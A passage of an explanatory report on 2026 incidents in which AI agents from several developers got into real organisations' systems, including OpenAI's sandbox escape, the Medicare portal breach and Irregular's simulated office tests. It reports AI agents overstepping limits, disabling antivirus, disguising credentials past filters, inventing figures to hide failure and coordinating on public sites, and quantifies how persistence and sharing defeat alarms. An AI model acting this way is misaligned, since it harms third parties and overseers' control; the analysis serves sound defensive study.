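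Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, concludes from the prompt that the models broke no rules but found loopholes in them, like a genie that grants a wish too literally. OpenAI's description of the prompt gives this some support, because the institute listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, and an unrelated software project was on neither list. But in a hacking exercise, a human tester would normally be expected to treat a list of permitted targets as ruling out all others.

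The institute found that some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. An impossible task may make such behaviour more likely, but it wasn't necessary here.

When the institute published, it was still working out the scope of a planned independent review by METR. In September, Anthropic announced a signed agreement for METR to investigate Anthropic's own four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It intended to assess the transcripts from the UK tests separately.

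### One faulty environment, four companies

Meta has disclosed far less. In early August it confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. In a statement carried by The News, Meta said the vulnerability was in "a third-party service" and compared the case to those at other companies. The news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered another company's internal systems. Meta did not confirm which model it was, according to Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*. Meta promised a full retrospective after its review, according to Rigsby's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test*.

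An Irregular spokesperson told Reuters that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. The issue had also affected OpenAI. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that one of its models had attacked a real website whose address happened to match a fictional target's name, much as Opus 4.7 had done. The model had also found and used credentials for the site.

Google's cases were the last to become public. Willison quotes a September news report in which Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered protected systems three times during Irregular's tests in May. The model guessed passwords in one case and used exposed credentials in the other two. Each time, it stopped the intrusion after identifying the company as real. Google had known about the cases since July but had not thought they warranted disclosure.

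The four developers trained their models separately, and each had at least one that entered a stranger's system. Their disclosures are better evidence about the models than about containment, because the companies used the same testing firm and the containment failures were therefore not independent. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the spread across developers suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training.

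Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, is less impressed: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incidents. Her explanation fits a model that attacks the wrong website because the site's name matches the target's, but it fits less well in the UK case, where the agent invented people and lied to a maintainer whom the task never mentioned.

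### Containment failures and misconfigurations

Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects in the same article to lumping the incidents together. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic's and Meta's tests had an accidental connection to the internet, and the UK institute had switched the connection on. The differences are easier to see case by case. (Meta's statement is too brief to include.)

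| Test | What stood in the agent's way | What the testers told it | What people got wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym | A closed network and, for some agents, an impossible task | To exploit only the named vulnerability | Relied on a shared service to keep the sandboxes closed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A target it could not crack | That it had no internet access | Left the internet open and gave the fictional company a real one's name |
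| Claude Mythos 5 | Sign-up checks on real websites | That it had no internet access | Left the internet open |
| Anthropic's research model | A target that had shut down | That it had no internet access | Left the internet open and let the target expire mid-task |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | A target it had cut off, and a stop command that failed | That it had no internet access | Left the internet open and broke the stop command |
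| UK institute | A hard task, sometimes with the wrong instructions | Which networks to attack, but not how to use the internet | Mixed up prompts and did not monitor the runs live |

These mistakes need different fixes. Checking that the sandbox was really offline would have prevented the incidents in Irregular's environment. That check would not have helped the UK institute, which wanted its agents online and needed a way to limit whom they could contact. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, but it needed a stronger barrier and a better response once agents got through. According to ComplexDiscovery, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly warns that organisations may fix the wrong thing if they confuse these failures.

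In Martin's view, nobody was watching in any of these cases: "You just don't test without monitoring." The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) adds that the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK cases all involved disabled safety filters and some route to the internet. Martin's point best fits Anthropic, which learned of the January incident only in August. The two affected organisations it managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions into their systems. At OpenAI, however, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff let the run continue.

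Anthropic now asks outside testers to monitor runs in real time, check beforehand that a task is solvable, and phrase limits as instructions (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). If a prompt says "You do not have internet access" and a misconfiguration makes that false, the model has a reason to treat real systems as fake. The instruction "You should not access the internet" applies whether or not the network is connected. But it only helps if the agent follows it, and many of OpenAI's agents had broken the rule against exploiting anything but the named vulnerability.

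## Does it happen in ordinary work, when nobody has asked for hacking?

The Hugging Face attack and the incidents at Anthropic, the UK institute and Meta all happened during hacking tests. An agent that only has to fetch a document has much less reason to see a break-in as part of the job. The evidence about such agents comes mainly from experiments in a made-up company and from OpenAI's records of its own models, one of which got into an Australian government website while researching medical spending.

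### Three office jobs in a simulated company

Irregular, the testing company whose environment had accidentally put several developers' models online, also studied agents that had not been asked to hack. It built a simulated network for a fictional company, MegaCorp, and gave agents three routine jobs there. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes what the agents did when they were blocked.

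In one job, a lead agent assigned a second agent, the analyst, to retrieve information from the company's internal wiki. The wiki denied the analyst access to a restricted document, but the lead agent did not accept this as a reason for failure and kept pressing for a result. The analyst then studied the wiki's source code, found a secret key that a programmer had left in it, and used the key to pose as an administrator and retrieve the document.

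Another agent managed a backup server and downloaded files when staff asked for them. Irregular had it download a file that was really malware, and the server's antivirus blocked the download. Instead of reporting the block, the agent tried to switch off the antivirus but lacked the rights. It then searched the server's files, found an administrator's password, used it to disable the antivirus and completed the download.

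In the remaining job, one agent wrote social media posts from technical documents and another reviewed them, while a filter checked outgoing text for secrets. A malicious user asked for a post that included system credentials. The filter blocked the first attempt, and the reviewing agent refused to approve the post because it was a security risk. The writing agent replied that management had approved the content and that failing would cost the company money. The reviewer gave in, and the agents disguised the password so that the filter missed it.

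Irregular says adversarial prompting caused none of this behaviour. That is hard to accept for the social media job, because the user wanted the leak, even though nobody told the agents to fool the filter. The wiki and backup server jobs are better evidence, because those requests were harmless or looked harmless.

The experiments show that routine jobs can lead to this behaviour, but not how often. In its summary, Irregular describes the models only as standard frontier models and says the behaviour appeared in "a meaningful fraction of runs", without giving a number.

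### "Find a way to proceed"

None of Irregular's prompts mentioned security or hacking, but some urged the agents to keep going, with phrases such as "in case of an error, analyze it and find a way to proceed" and "this task is urgent and must be completed". A sceptic could say the agents did what the prompts asked.

This is partly right, since neither phrase makes an exception for refusals. The pressure can also grow as it passes between agents. According to Irregular, the lead agent had been told to persist, so it rejected the analyst's reports of failure and demanded creative workarounds in much stronger terms than any human had written.

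Still, few office workers who read "find a way to proceed" would take it as permission to use an administrator's password. Irregular points out that developers commonly put such phrases in prompts because they help agents finish more tasks. If so, the objection weakens the claim that agents do this without encouragement. But the experiments are then a better guide to what companies should expect, since many will write similar prompts.

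Irregular lists the phrases as one of four contributing factors. The others are free use of code and commands, obstacles that look like puzzles to a model with security knowledge, and agents that push each other to go further. Irregular's summary doesn't compare the same jobs with and without the phrases, so we can't tell from it how much they matter.

### Results that were meant to stay on Slack

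OpenAI saw something similar when a limited group at the company began using an internal model, which behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. The model was built to work alone for very long periods, and in May 2026 OpenAI announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, gives two main examples of the behavior.

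OpenAI had the model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to adjust the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit results on GitHub as a public pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. The sandbox was supposed to prevent the model from opening one. The model spent about an hour looking for a vulnerability in the sandbox, found one, and opened the pull request.

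OpenAI closed it quickly, but other entrants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 that credits OpenAI's model. The episode seems to have done little damage beyond giving away a piece of research, which OpenAI could not undo.

The model had two conflicting instructions, so it did not simply ignore an order. An employee would probably have put OpenAI's Slack instruction first, because the contest's organisers have no say over what the company publishes. The sandbox should have removed any doubt, since it blocked exactly what that instruction ruled out. The conflict explains why the model set out to open a pull request, but not why it spent an hour getting past a barrier to do so.

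OpenAI says that earlier models gave up on the pull request when they failed to find a way out, so they, like the new model, had apparently taken the contest's instructions to apply to them. The difference was that the new model kept trying and succeeded. OpenAI describes the earlier models as less persistent, but also says that they failed to find vulnerabilities, so skill may have mattered as much as persistence.

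Forgetting may also have contributed. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. It does not say whether the model had forgotten the Slack instruction in this case. Even if it had, it still faced the sandbox's restrictions for the whole hour.

In OpenAI's other example, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to recover their private solutions from the system that ran the evaluation. A security scanner detected a credential in the attempt and blocked it. The model then disguised the credential to get it past the scanner, and openly told the user why. In this case, the model had not been instructed to do otherwise.

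OpenAI paused access to the model, retrained it, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time, and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. OpenAI rated all the actions the monitor missed as low in severity. In one of these cases, which began in a very ordinary way, a computing resource the model had been using disappeared, and the model searched its user's other machines and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into other employees' machines.

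On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the details, but objected to treating such behaviour as a practical problem to be contained. Mowshowitz considers a model getting round its restrictions to finish a task, when the user obviously would not want it to, an example of "the most classic alignment failure of all".

### OpenAI's list of incidents

For a while, outsiders found cases before OpenAI disclosed them. In early September, researchers and journalists revealed that OpenAI's agents had been using a German programming wiki as a message board. Fortune (2026) then reported traces on other sites, many left by agents with routine assignments. Agents working on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa had exchanged more than 100 messages on public text-sharing sites. Other agents querying the FBI's crime data had left their queries and one user's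 access key in a public log at Vanderbilt University. Fortune quotes a remark that "almost anyone" could acquire such keys, so the agents may have been using a stranger's key to get data that was open to anybody who signed up.

On 17 September OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models and disclosed six incidents. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still keep cases to itself (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the list had grown to 19. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), most of the incidents took place in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

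The number 19 is not a count of break-ins. In one case a model wrote notes telling itself not to be subservient, and in another a model made up a source because its instructions asked for a citation. But several began when an agent lacked something it needed for a task that had nothing to do with hacking:

| What the agent was doing | What it lacked | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting hospital bed data | Permission from a government website, which refused its request | Bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data |
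| Answering a question about earnings in a California county | The figures | Used exposed credentials without permission, still found nothing and invented the figures |
| Working under instructions to use only local files | Access to other agents' files | Exchanged files through public websites |
| Completing a task that involved a payment | A cryptocurrency wallet of its own | Paid from a wallet whose details it had found in public |

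The hospital case, which OpenAI classed as critical, is the closest match to the office example of a refused report. The website refused the agent, which then overrode the refusal. Its written reasoning included doubts about whether this was ethical.

The earnings question is less dramatic but in some ways more useful, because the agent used credentials that were not its own and still failed to get the data. It then hid the failure by inventing figures. A user who received them would have had no sign of the intrusion or the missing data.

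An agent can break into systems even when nothing has blocked its path. In OpenAI's other critical incident from October's batch, a model started by looking up public data, then got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them.

### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian case is the best documented, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from those messages.

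OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent ran without the safeguards usual in the company's public models. It first tried to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, and failed. At about four or five in the morning of 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes figures about the country's public health insurance scheme. (The AI Incident Database, a public register, dates the event to 18 June, probably because of the time difference.)

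According to the register, the site blocked the agent repeatedly. The agent found a flaw in the public reporting page that let it run instructions on the server without an account or password. In its later email to the Australian authorities, OpenAI said the agent had read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or set up lasting access. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's finding that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

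None of the internal files OpenAI lists would obviously help work out what Australia spends on medicine. Reading a server's settings and writing a test file look more like steps towards the data, or checks on how much access the agent had.

Nobody in Australia noticed the incident. OpenAI recorded it internally by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, during a review of past training and evaluation runs. It told no one else until four weeks later, on 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The agency's staff found the email in a routine check the next afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and informed the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email arrived.

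Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had made the breach public by 24 September. He complained about OpenAI's delay (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026) and said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which says the events happened "during internal training and evaluation". The apology refers to unauthorised access to Australian government "websites", but later press accounts describe the portal as the only confirmed case. In early October, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised again to members of the Australian Parliament, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

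At the end of September, the Australian government ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). On 10 November it announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report security incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. It also accepted all 18 recommendations from a review by government agencies. One was to consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model it developed.

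At the announcement, Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Several Australian AI experts had wanted OpenAI prosecuted. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

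The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Prime Minister's department (PM&C), finds that the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were both inadequate. It also faults the government, whose procedures for cyber incidents are designed for malicious attackers and did not fit an agent doing research. Officials were unsure whether the event was anything new, so they were slow to consider what it meant beyond one vulnerable server. The review says more such incidents are likely.

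### More than 100 notices

By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" connected with its models. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), this activity included bypassing access restrictions, using exposed credentials, running commands through websites and turning public pages into message boards.

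OpenAI also sends a notice when it can't tell whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public, so the 100 organisations were not necessarily all hacked. In some cases, an agent may only have read a page that the organisation had forgotten to hide. The figure doesn't separate ordinary tasks from hacking tests, and we can't calculate a rate from it without knowing in how many tasks agents met a barrier and behaved well.

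The notices do show that the behaviour affected far more than a few websites. The number of affected organisations could also be higher than the notices indicate. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. AI systems picked out possible cases for human investigators, who would not have seen any that the systems missed. When the figure came out, the company expected to send more notices, though it had found no other compromise on the scale of the Hugging Face attack.

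### Whose agents were these?

Agents doing ordinary work can behave like agents in hacking tests. The hospital and Medicare agents had no instructions to attack anything, but when they were refused, each kept looking and got past the refusal through a weakness in someone else's system. Hacking prompts alone therefore can't explain this behavior.

It is much less certain whether customers should expect this from the agents they use. The Slack case, the hospital data and the Medicare portal all involved internal OpenAI models, and OpenAI described the one in the hospital case as "highly persistent". The Medicare agent also lacked the usual safeguards. Its task was ordinary, but OpenAI was training or evaluating its models at the time, and an agent in that position may be trying to earn a high score as well as find the answer.

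OpenAI's search method adds to the imbalance. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of evaluation and training runs, which would not have caught a customer's agent doing the same thing. The lack of customer cases on its list is therefore weak evidence that they don't happen.

There are some signs that this happens in ordinary work. The cryptocurrency payment happened in testing, but it involved a model from the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol family. Irregular used standard models and cites two incidents outside its laboratory. In February 2026, a programming agent trying to stop a web server was blocked by an authentication barrier, found another route to full control of the machine, and used it without asking. In the other incident, a model collected access tokens from its environment, including one it had identified as another user's. Anthropic's log of overeager behaviour contains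 a similar search for keys.

These cases are smaller than the Hugging Face attack. Most involve one or two weaknesses and stay within a single system, perhaps because an agent asked for a table of figures can stop once it has them. The backup agent in Irregular's experiment started with an ordinary account and switched off the server's protection using only a password from a forgotten file.

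## How do small weaknesses add up to a way through?

The backup agent in Irregular's experiment needed only one forgotten password, but the agents that got into Hugging Face had to combine several weaknesses. No weakness was enough by itself to get them from a closed sandbox to another company's servers. Defenders find such combinations hard to see because they usually examine weaknesses one at a time.

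### Drawing access as a graph

Security specialists can show how weaknesses combine by drawing a computer system as an attack graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a kind of access, such as an ordinary account, a readable folder or control of a server. An arrow from one point to another means that whoever has the first kind of access can use it to get the second. Some arrows exist by design, like the one from the office agent to its manager's mailbox, and others exist because of a mistake.

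On such a graph, the office's forgotten password, project folder and backup key form a path from the agent's own account to the restricted report, though each lapse looks minor by itself. Rating each weakness separately misses this, because how much a weakness matters depends on what it lets the agent reach.

Checking every combination of weaknesses by hand is impractical. Ten weaknesses can be arranged into 90 ordered pairs and 720 ordered triples, almost all of them useless to an attacker. An agent can search them anyway. AISI describes a misconfiguration, found by a model for less than £150, that let an ordinary user of a shared computing platform reach other users' work and data in five independent steps, without those users doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

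The individual steps don't have to be clever. The journalist Alexander Martin writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that in most of the summer's incidents, models got into real systems by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

### Why a permitted service is part of the boundary

On the graph, a sandbox's boundary consists of every arrow that leads out of it, including the ones its designers intended. One intended arrow led to OpenAI's package service. The company had chosen the service partly for safety, since sandboxes that fetched software from an internal copy didn't have to contact public websites. But the service itself was online, so a flaw in it let agents use its internet connection.

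Paths also led from the service back into the research environment. OpenAI reports that an agent replaced a stored piece of software there with its own version, which would have run on any machine that fetched it. The company found no evidence that any machine did.

A designer therefore has to consider what an agent could reach if it took over every service it is allowed to talk to. Agents in OpenAI's sandboxes could have reached the internet this way.

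### What repeated attempts do to the odds

A made-up example shows how much persistence matters. Suppose a path has five steps that an agent must complete in order. Each attempt at a step succeeds with probability 0.2, regardless of what happened before, and a completed step stays completed.

If each of five steps has a 20% chance of success and the agent gets one attempt per step, its chance of finishing is 0.2^5, or 1 in 3,125. A reviewer could reasonably call that path impractical.

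With 20 attempts per step, the agent fails a step only if all 20 fail, which has a probability of 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. Its chance of completing all five steps is then (1 − 0.8^20)^5, or about 94%, even though its skill and the weaknesses are the same as before.

Next, add an alarm. Each attempt, successful or not, now carries a 5% chance that the defenders catch the agent and stop it for good. An attempt can end in three ways:

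- The agent succeeds unnoticed, with probability 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19.
- The defenders catch it, with probability 0.05.
- It fails unnoticed, with probability 0.76, and can try again.

The agent can try again after an unnoticed failure. With unlimited attempts, its chance of completing a step is therefore 0.19/(0.19 + 0.05), or about 79%. Its chance of completing all five steps is at most (0.19/0.24)^5, or about 31%.

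| Attempts allowed per step | Chance of finishing, no alarm | Chance of finishing uncaught, with the alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 14% | 7% |
| 10 | 57% | 22% |
| 20 | 94% | 30% |
| No limit | 100% | 31% |

The alarm misses 19 attempts out of 20, but it still cuts the persistent agent's chance of getting through by about two thirds, because each new attempt is another opportunity to catch it. This reduction depends on the run being stopped after an alert. When OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the alert of 27 June, the figures in the column without an alarm effectively still applied.

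The alarm is also less effective against a more skilled agent, which needs fewer attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2, the ceiling rises from 31% to 54%.

Criminals' use of agents seems to fit this pattern. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but says "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", as Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency says AI has added speed, scale and persistence, at lower cost.

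### Real attempts are not independent

The example assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier ones. Suppose instead that 20% of steps are easy and the rest are impossible. The first attempt at a randomly chosen step still has a 20% chance of success, but retrying after a failure never helps. The agent's chance of getting through five such steps stays at 0.03% however often it tries.

Real tasks fall somewhere in between. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave two models up to six hours per task in *ExploitGym*, the paper that introduced the benchmark used in OpenAI's test. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved about 15 tasks after half an hour and then made almost no progress. Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. Extra time apparently does little for a model unless it can build on its earlier attempts.

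An agent can also miss a way through by giving up early. In the paper's main test, with a two-hour limit, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while its predecessor solved 15. The newer model often judged a vulnerability unusable and stopped, spending an average of 14 minutes on a task, compared with 67 for the older model. Some of those judgements may have been right, since the researchers don't know which tasks are possible.

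Steps can also depend on each other. One administrator's password may complete three steps at once, which makes the path easier than multiplying the odds of each step would suggest. There may also be a second path. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured 69 of its 226 flags through a vulnerability other than the assigned one, and GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its 210 that way. Usually the agent had come across a more powerful flaw nearby. Less often, it concluded that the assigned flaw was unusable and looked for another.

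Alarms aren't independent across attempts either. A monitor that can't detect a certain kind of action will miss it 20 times out of 20, while one that can may catch the first attempt.

### How well models do when asked

Mythos Preview captured the flag through the assigned vulnerability in 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 in 120 and GPT-5.4 in 54. No other model did so in more than 15.

Wang and colleagues had turned off the AI developers' filters against hacking and the standard defences of the software under attack. When they repeated the successful tasks with the software's defences on, Mythos Preview solved 45 and GPT-5.5 solved 21. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 solved none.

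An ExploitGym task corresponds roughly to one arrow on the graph. To test whole paths, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack from first access to final goal. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that takes human professionals about 20 hours. It completed the full attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI results reported in Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*.

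Agents do better on these ranges when they keep working for longer, and an operator can make that possible by paying for more computing. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study on the institute's website, compares seven models on The Last Ones and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in computing effort per attempt brought a similar improvement, with no sign of levelling off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved results by up to 59%.

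The newest range, Zero Energy, is much harder. It has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a route for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
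| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives these figures and reports that the range took five months to build. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

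The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. More generally, AISI acknowledges that its ranges have lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. The scores are therefore comparable to the first column of results in the example, where there is no alarm. They are good evidence that models can find and follow a long path by themselves, but weak evidence about what would happen if someone tried to stop them.

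Real products are still harder than simulations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware without planted flaws. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and, oddly, 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top tier. On a separate set of multi-step scenarios, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Other measures also show fast progress. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. In a later system card, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 its strongest models to date for cyber work.

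### What agents gain by sharing

Suppose 20 agents try the five-step path without the alarm, and each gets one attempt per step, so at most five in total. If they work separately, each has a 0.03% chance of finishing, and the chance that at least one does is about 0.6%. If they share every success, the group gets 20 attempts at each step, and its chance of finishing rises to 94%.

Sharing works because a stolen password or a successful method takes almost no effort to copy. It also lets weaker agents get further than they could alone. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, yet one of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server by copying another agent's method.

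Agents also contribute more when they have different strengths. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved 56 tasks that no other model solved, and GPT-5.5 solved 26 that no other model did. Across all models and runs, including the six-hour ones, 239 tasks were solved by at least one agent, although no model solved more than 157 within two hours. These agents weren't cooperating, so the total only suggests what a mixed group could solve.

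Sharing also weakens the alarm. The 31% ceiling holds only if catching an agent ends the attack. If another agent can continue from the caught agent's notes, the progress is kept, and with 20 attempts per step the group's chance of success rises back to 93%. Defenders who catch one agent therefore have to stop the others too, or replace the credentials and close the routes they have shared.

### Layers that do not fail together

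Adding more barriers of the same kind does little to stop a persistent agent. In the example without an alarm, a sixth step as hard as the others lowers the agent's chance of finishing from 94% to 93%. With the alarm and unlimited attempts, it lowers the chance from 31% to 25%. An extra barrier helps much more if it is far harder to pass or if failed attempts on it set off an alarm.

Barriers are also more likely to fail together if they depend on the same system. Suppose three controls each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time. But if they all depend on the same login system, and its flaws cause most of their failures, that figure could be close to 10%. OpenAI's package service was this kind of shared point of failure.

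OpenAI now argues for several overlapping, independent controls to prevent, detect and limit each kind of intrusion. It also warns that models may attack these controls. An agent that takes over a machine can turn off a monitor running on it, much as the backup agent turned off the antivirus.

Independence is hard to preserve, however. OpenAI notes that several apparently unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap. On the graph, each change may add an arrow that looks harmless to the person making the change. OpenAI recommends that organisations have their own agents continually test whether their most important protections still hold. Such searches appear affordable, since the whole project that uncovered AISI's five-step path used less than £1,000 worth of tokens.

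## How often does it happen, and what raises the rate?

How much effort a company should put into such defences depends partly on how often agents try to get past them. Taken at face value, two published rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, while the UK institute found unapproved actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12.

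### Why these two figures don't compare

The two organisations counted different things. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. UK AISI counted any action against real people or organisations that went beyond the test, including failed actions. Anthropic would probably not have counted UK AISI's most serious case, the attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project, because a maintainer rejected the code.

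The agents also had different opportunities. All the UK institute's agents had a hard hacking task and an open internet connection. Many of Anthropic's runs may have lacked one or the other.

The overall rate also depends on which models are tested. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the institute's ten bad runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for the tenth. The other five models had none in 44 runs combined. At these rates, the institute would have seen about 26 bad runs if every run had used Mythos 5, and three or four if every run had used Sol. The other models averaged only about nine runs each, which is too few to show that they are safer than Sol.

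Finally, the institute could have experts read its runs, while Anthropic relied on an AI search, which missed one incident. When Anthropic widened the search to 481 million transcripts, a first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review. With seven known bad runs, the apparent rate fell to one in 69 million, because the extra transcripts included training runs and tests unrelated to hacking.

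Even within one set of records, the rate depends on the definition. Wijk and colleagues used AI classifiers to look for agents interested in tampering with their own transcripts. The classifiers flagged at least 20% of agents under a narrow definition and around 50% under looser ones, which included some other kinds of interference with the scorer.

The rate also depends on which agents are counted. At most about 3.5% of the tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, compared with more than 90% of those that had already spent four hours on the message board.

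A count of break-ins is really a product of several numbers:

*break-ins found = runs × share that meet a barrier × share of those that try to get past it × share of attempts that succeed × share of successes that reviewers find*

Only the share of blocked agents that try to get around the barrier measures how willing agents are to do so. Searches of old records mix that share with other factors, such as how often agents meet a barrier. Experiments can isolate it by putting a barrier in front of every agent, which is one reason their rates are so much higher than those from records.

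### Hard tasks and long runs

In ExploitGym, the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were mostly difficult ones. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These were 22% of all tasks but 93% of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the assigned vulnerability. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 that no model has solved. Both figures could be right, because agents sometimes capture a flag through a different flaw and OpenAI's scoring did not check which flaw they used. A task could then be impossible as set and still count as solved. Some of the 198 may also be possible but too hard for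 any of the models so far.

OpenAI also looked at reasoning effort, roughly how much text a model may write while thinking. It gave some agents far larger budgets than its public products allow. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the message board. The agents rarely gave up on a task, and over time they often turned to prohibited methods.

The effects of difficulty and effort are hard to separate. An agent's run ends when it solves its task and submits the answer, but an agent with an unsolvable task keeps going until its budget runs out. A bigger budget gives it more time to come across the board. Difficulty may make agents more willing to break rules, or it may just keep them running longer.

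Both findings are also correlations within a single incident, in which the agents influenced each other. A few agents that arrived early with hard tasks could have drawn in many of the others. A cleaner test would give separate agents the same amount of time on possible and impossible versions of the same task, with no board to find.

Comparing incidents doesn't show how much an impossible task raises the rate either. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a survey of incidents, records whether each agent's task was feasible. It lists the tasks behind the Hugging Face attack and Mythos 5's malicious package as infeasible, but it lists the NanoGPT contest and a benchmark during which the model Kimi K3 got out to the internet as feasible. Because the survey covers only incidents, it leaves out the agents that met an impossible task and stopped.

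### Blocking agents on purpose

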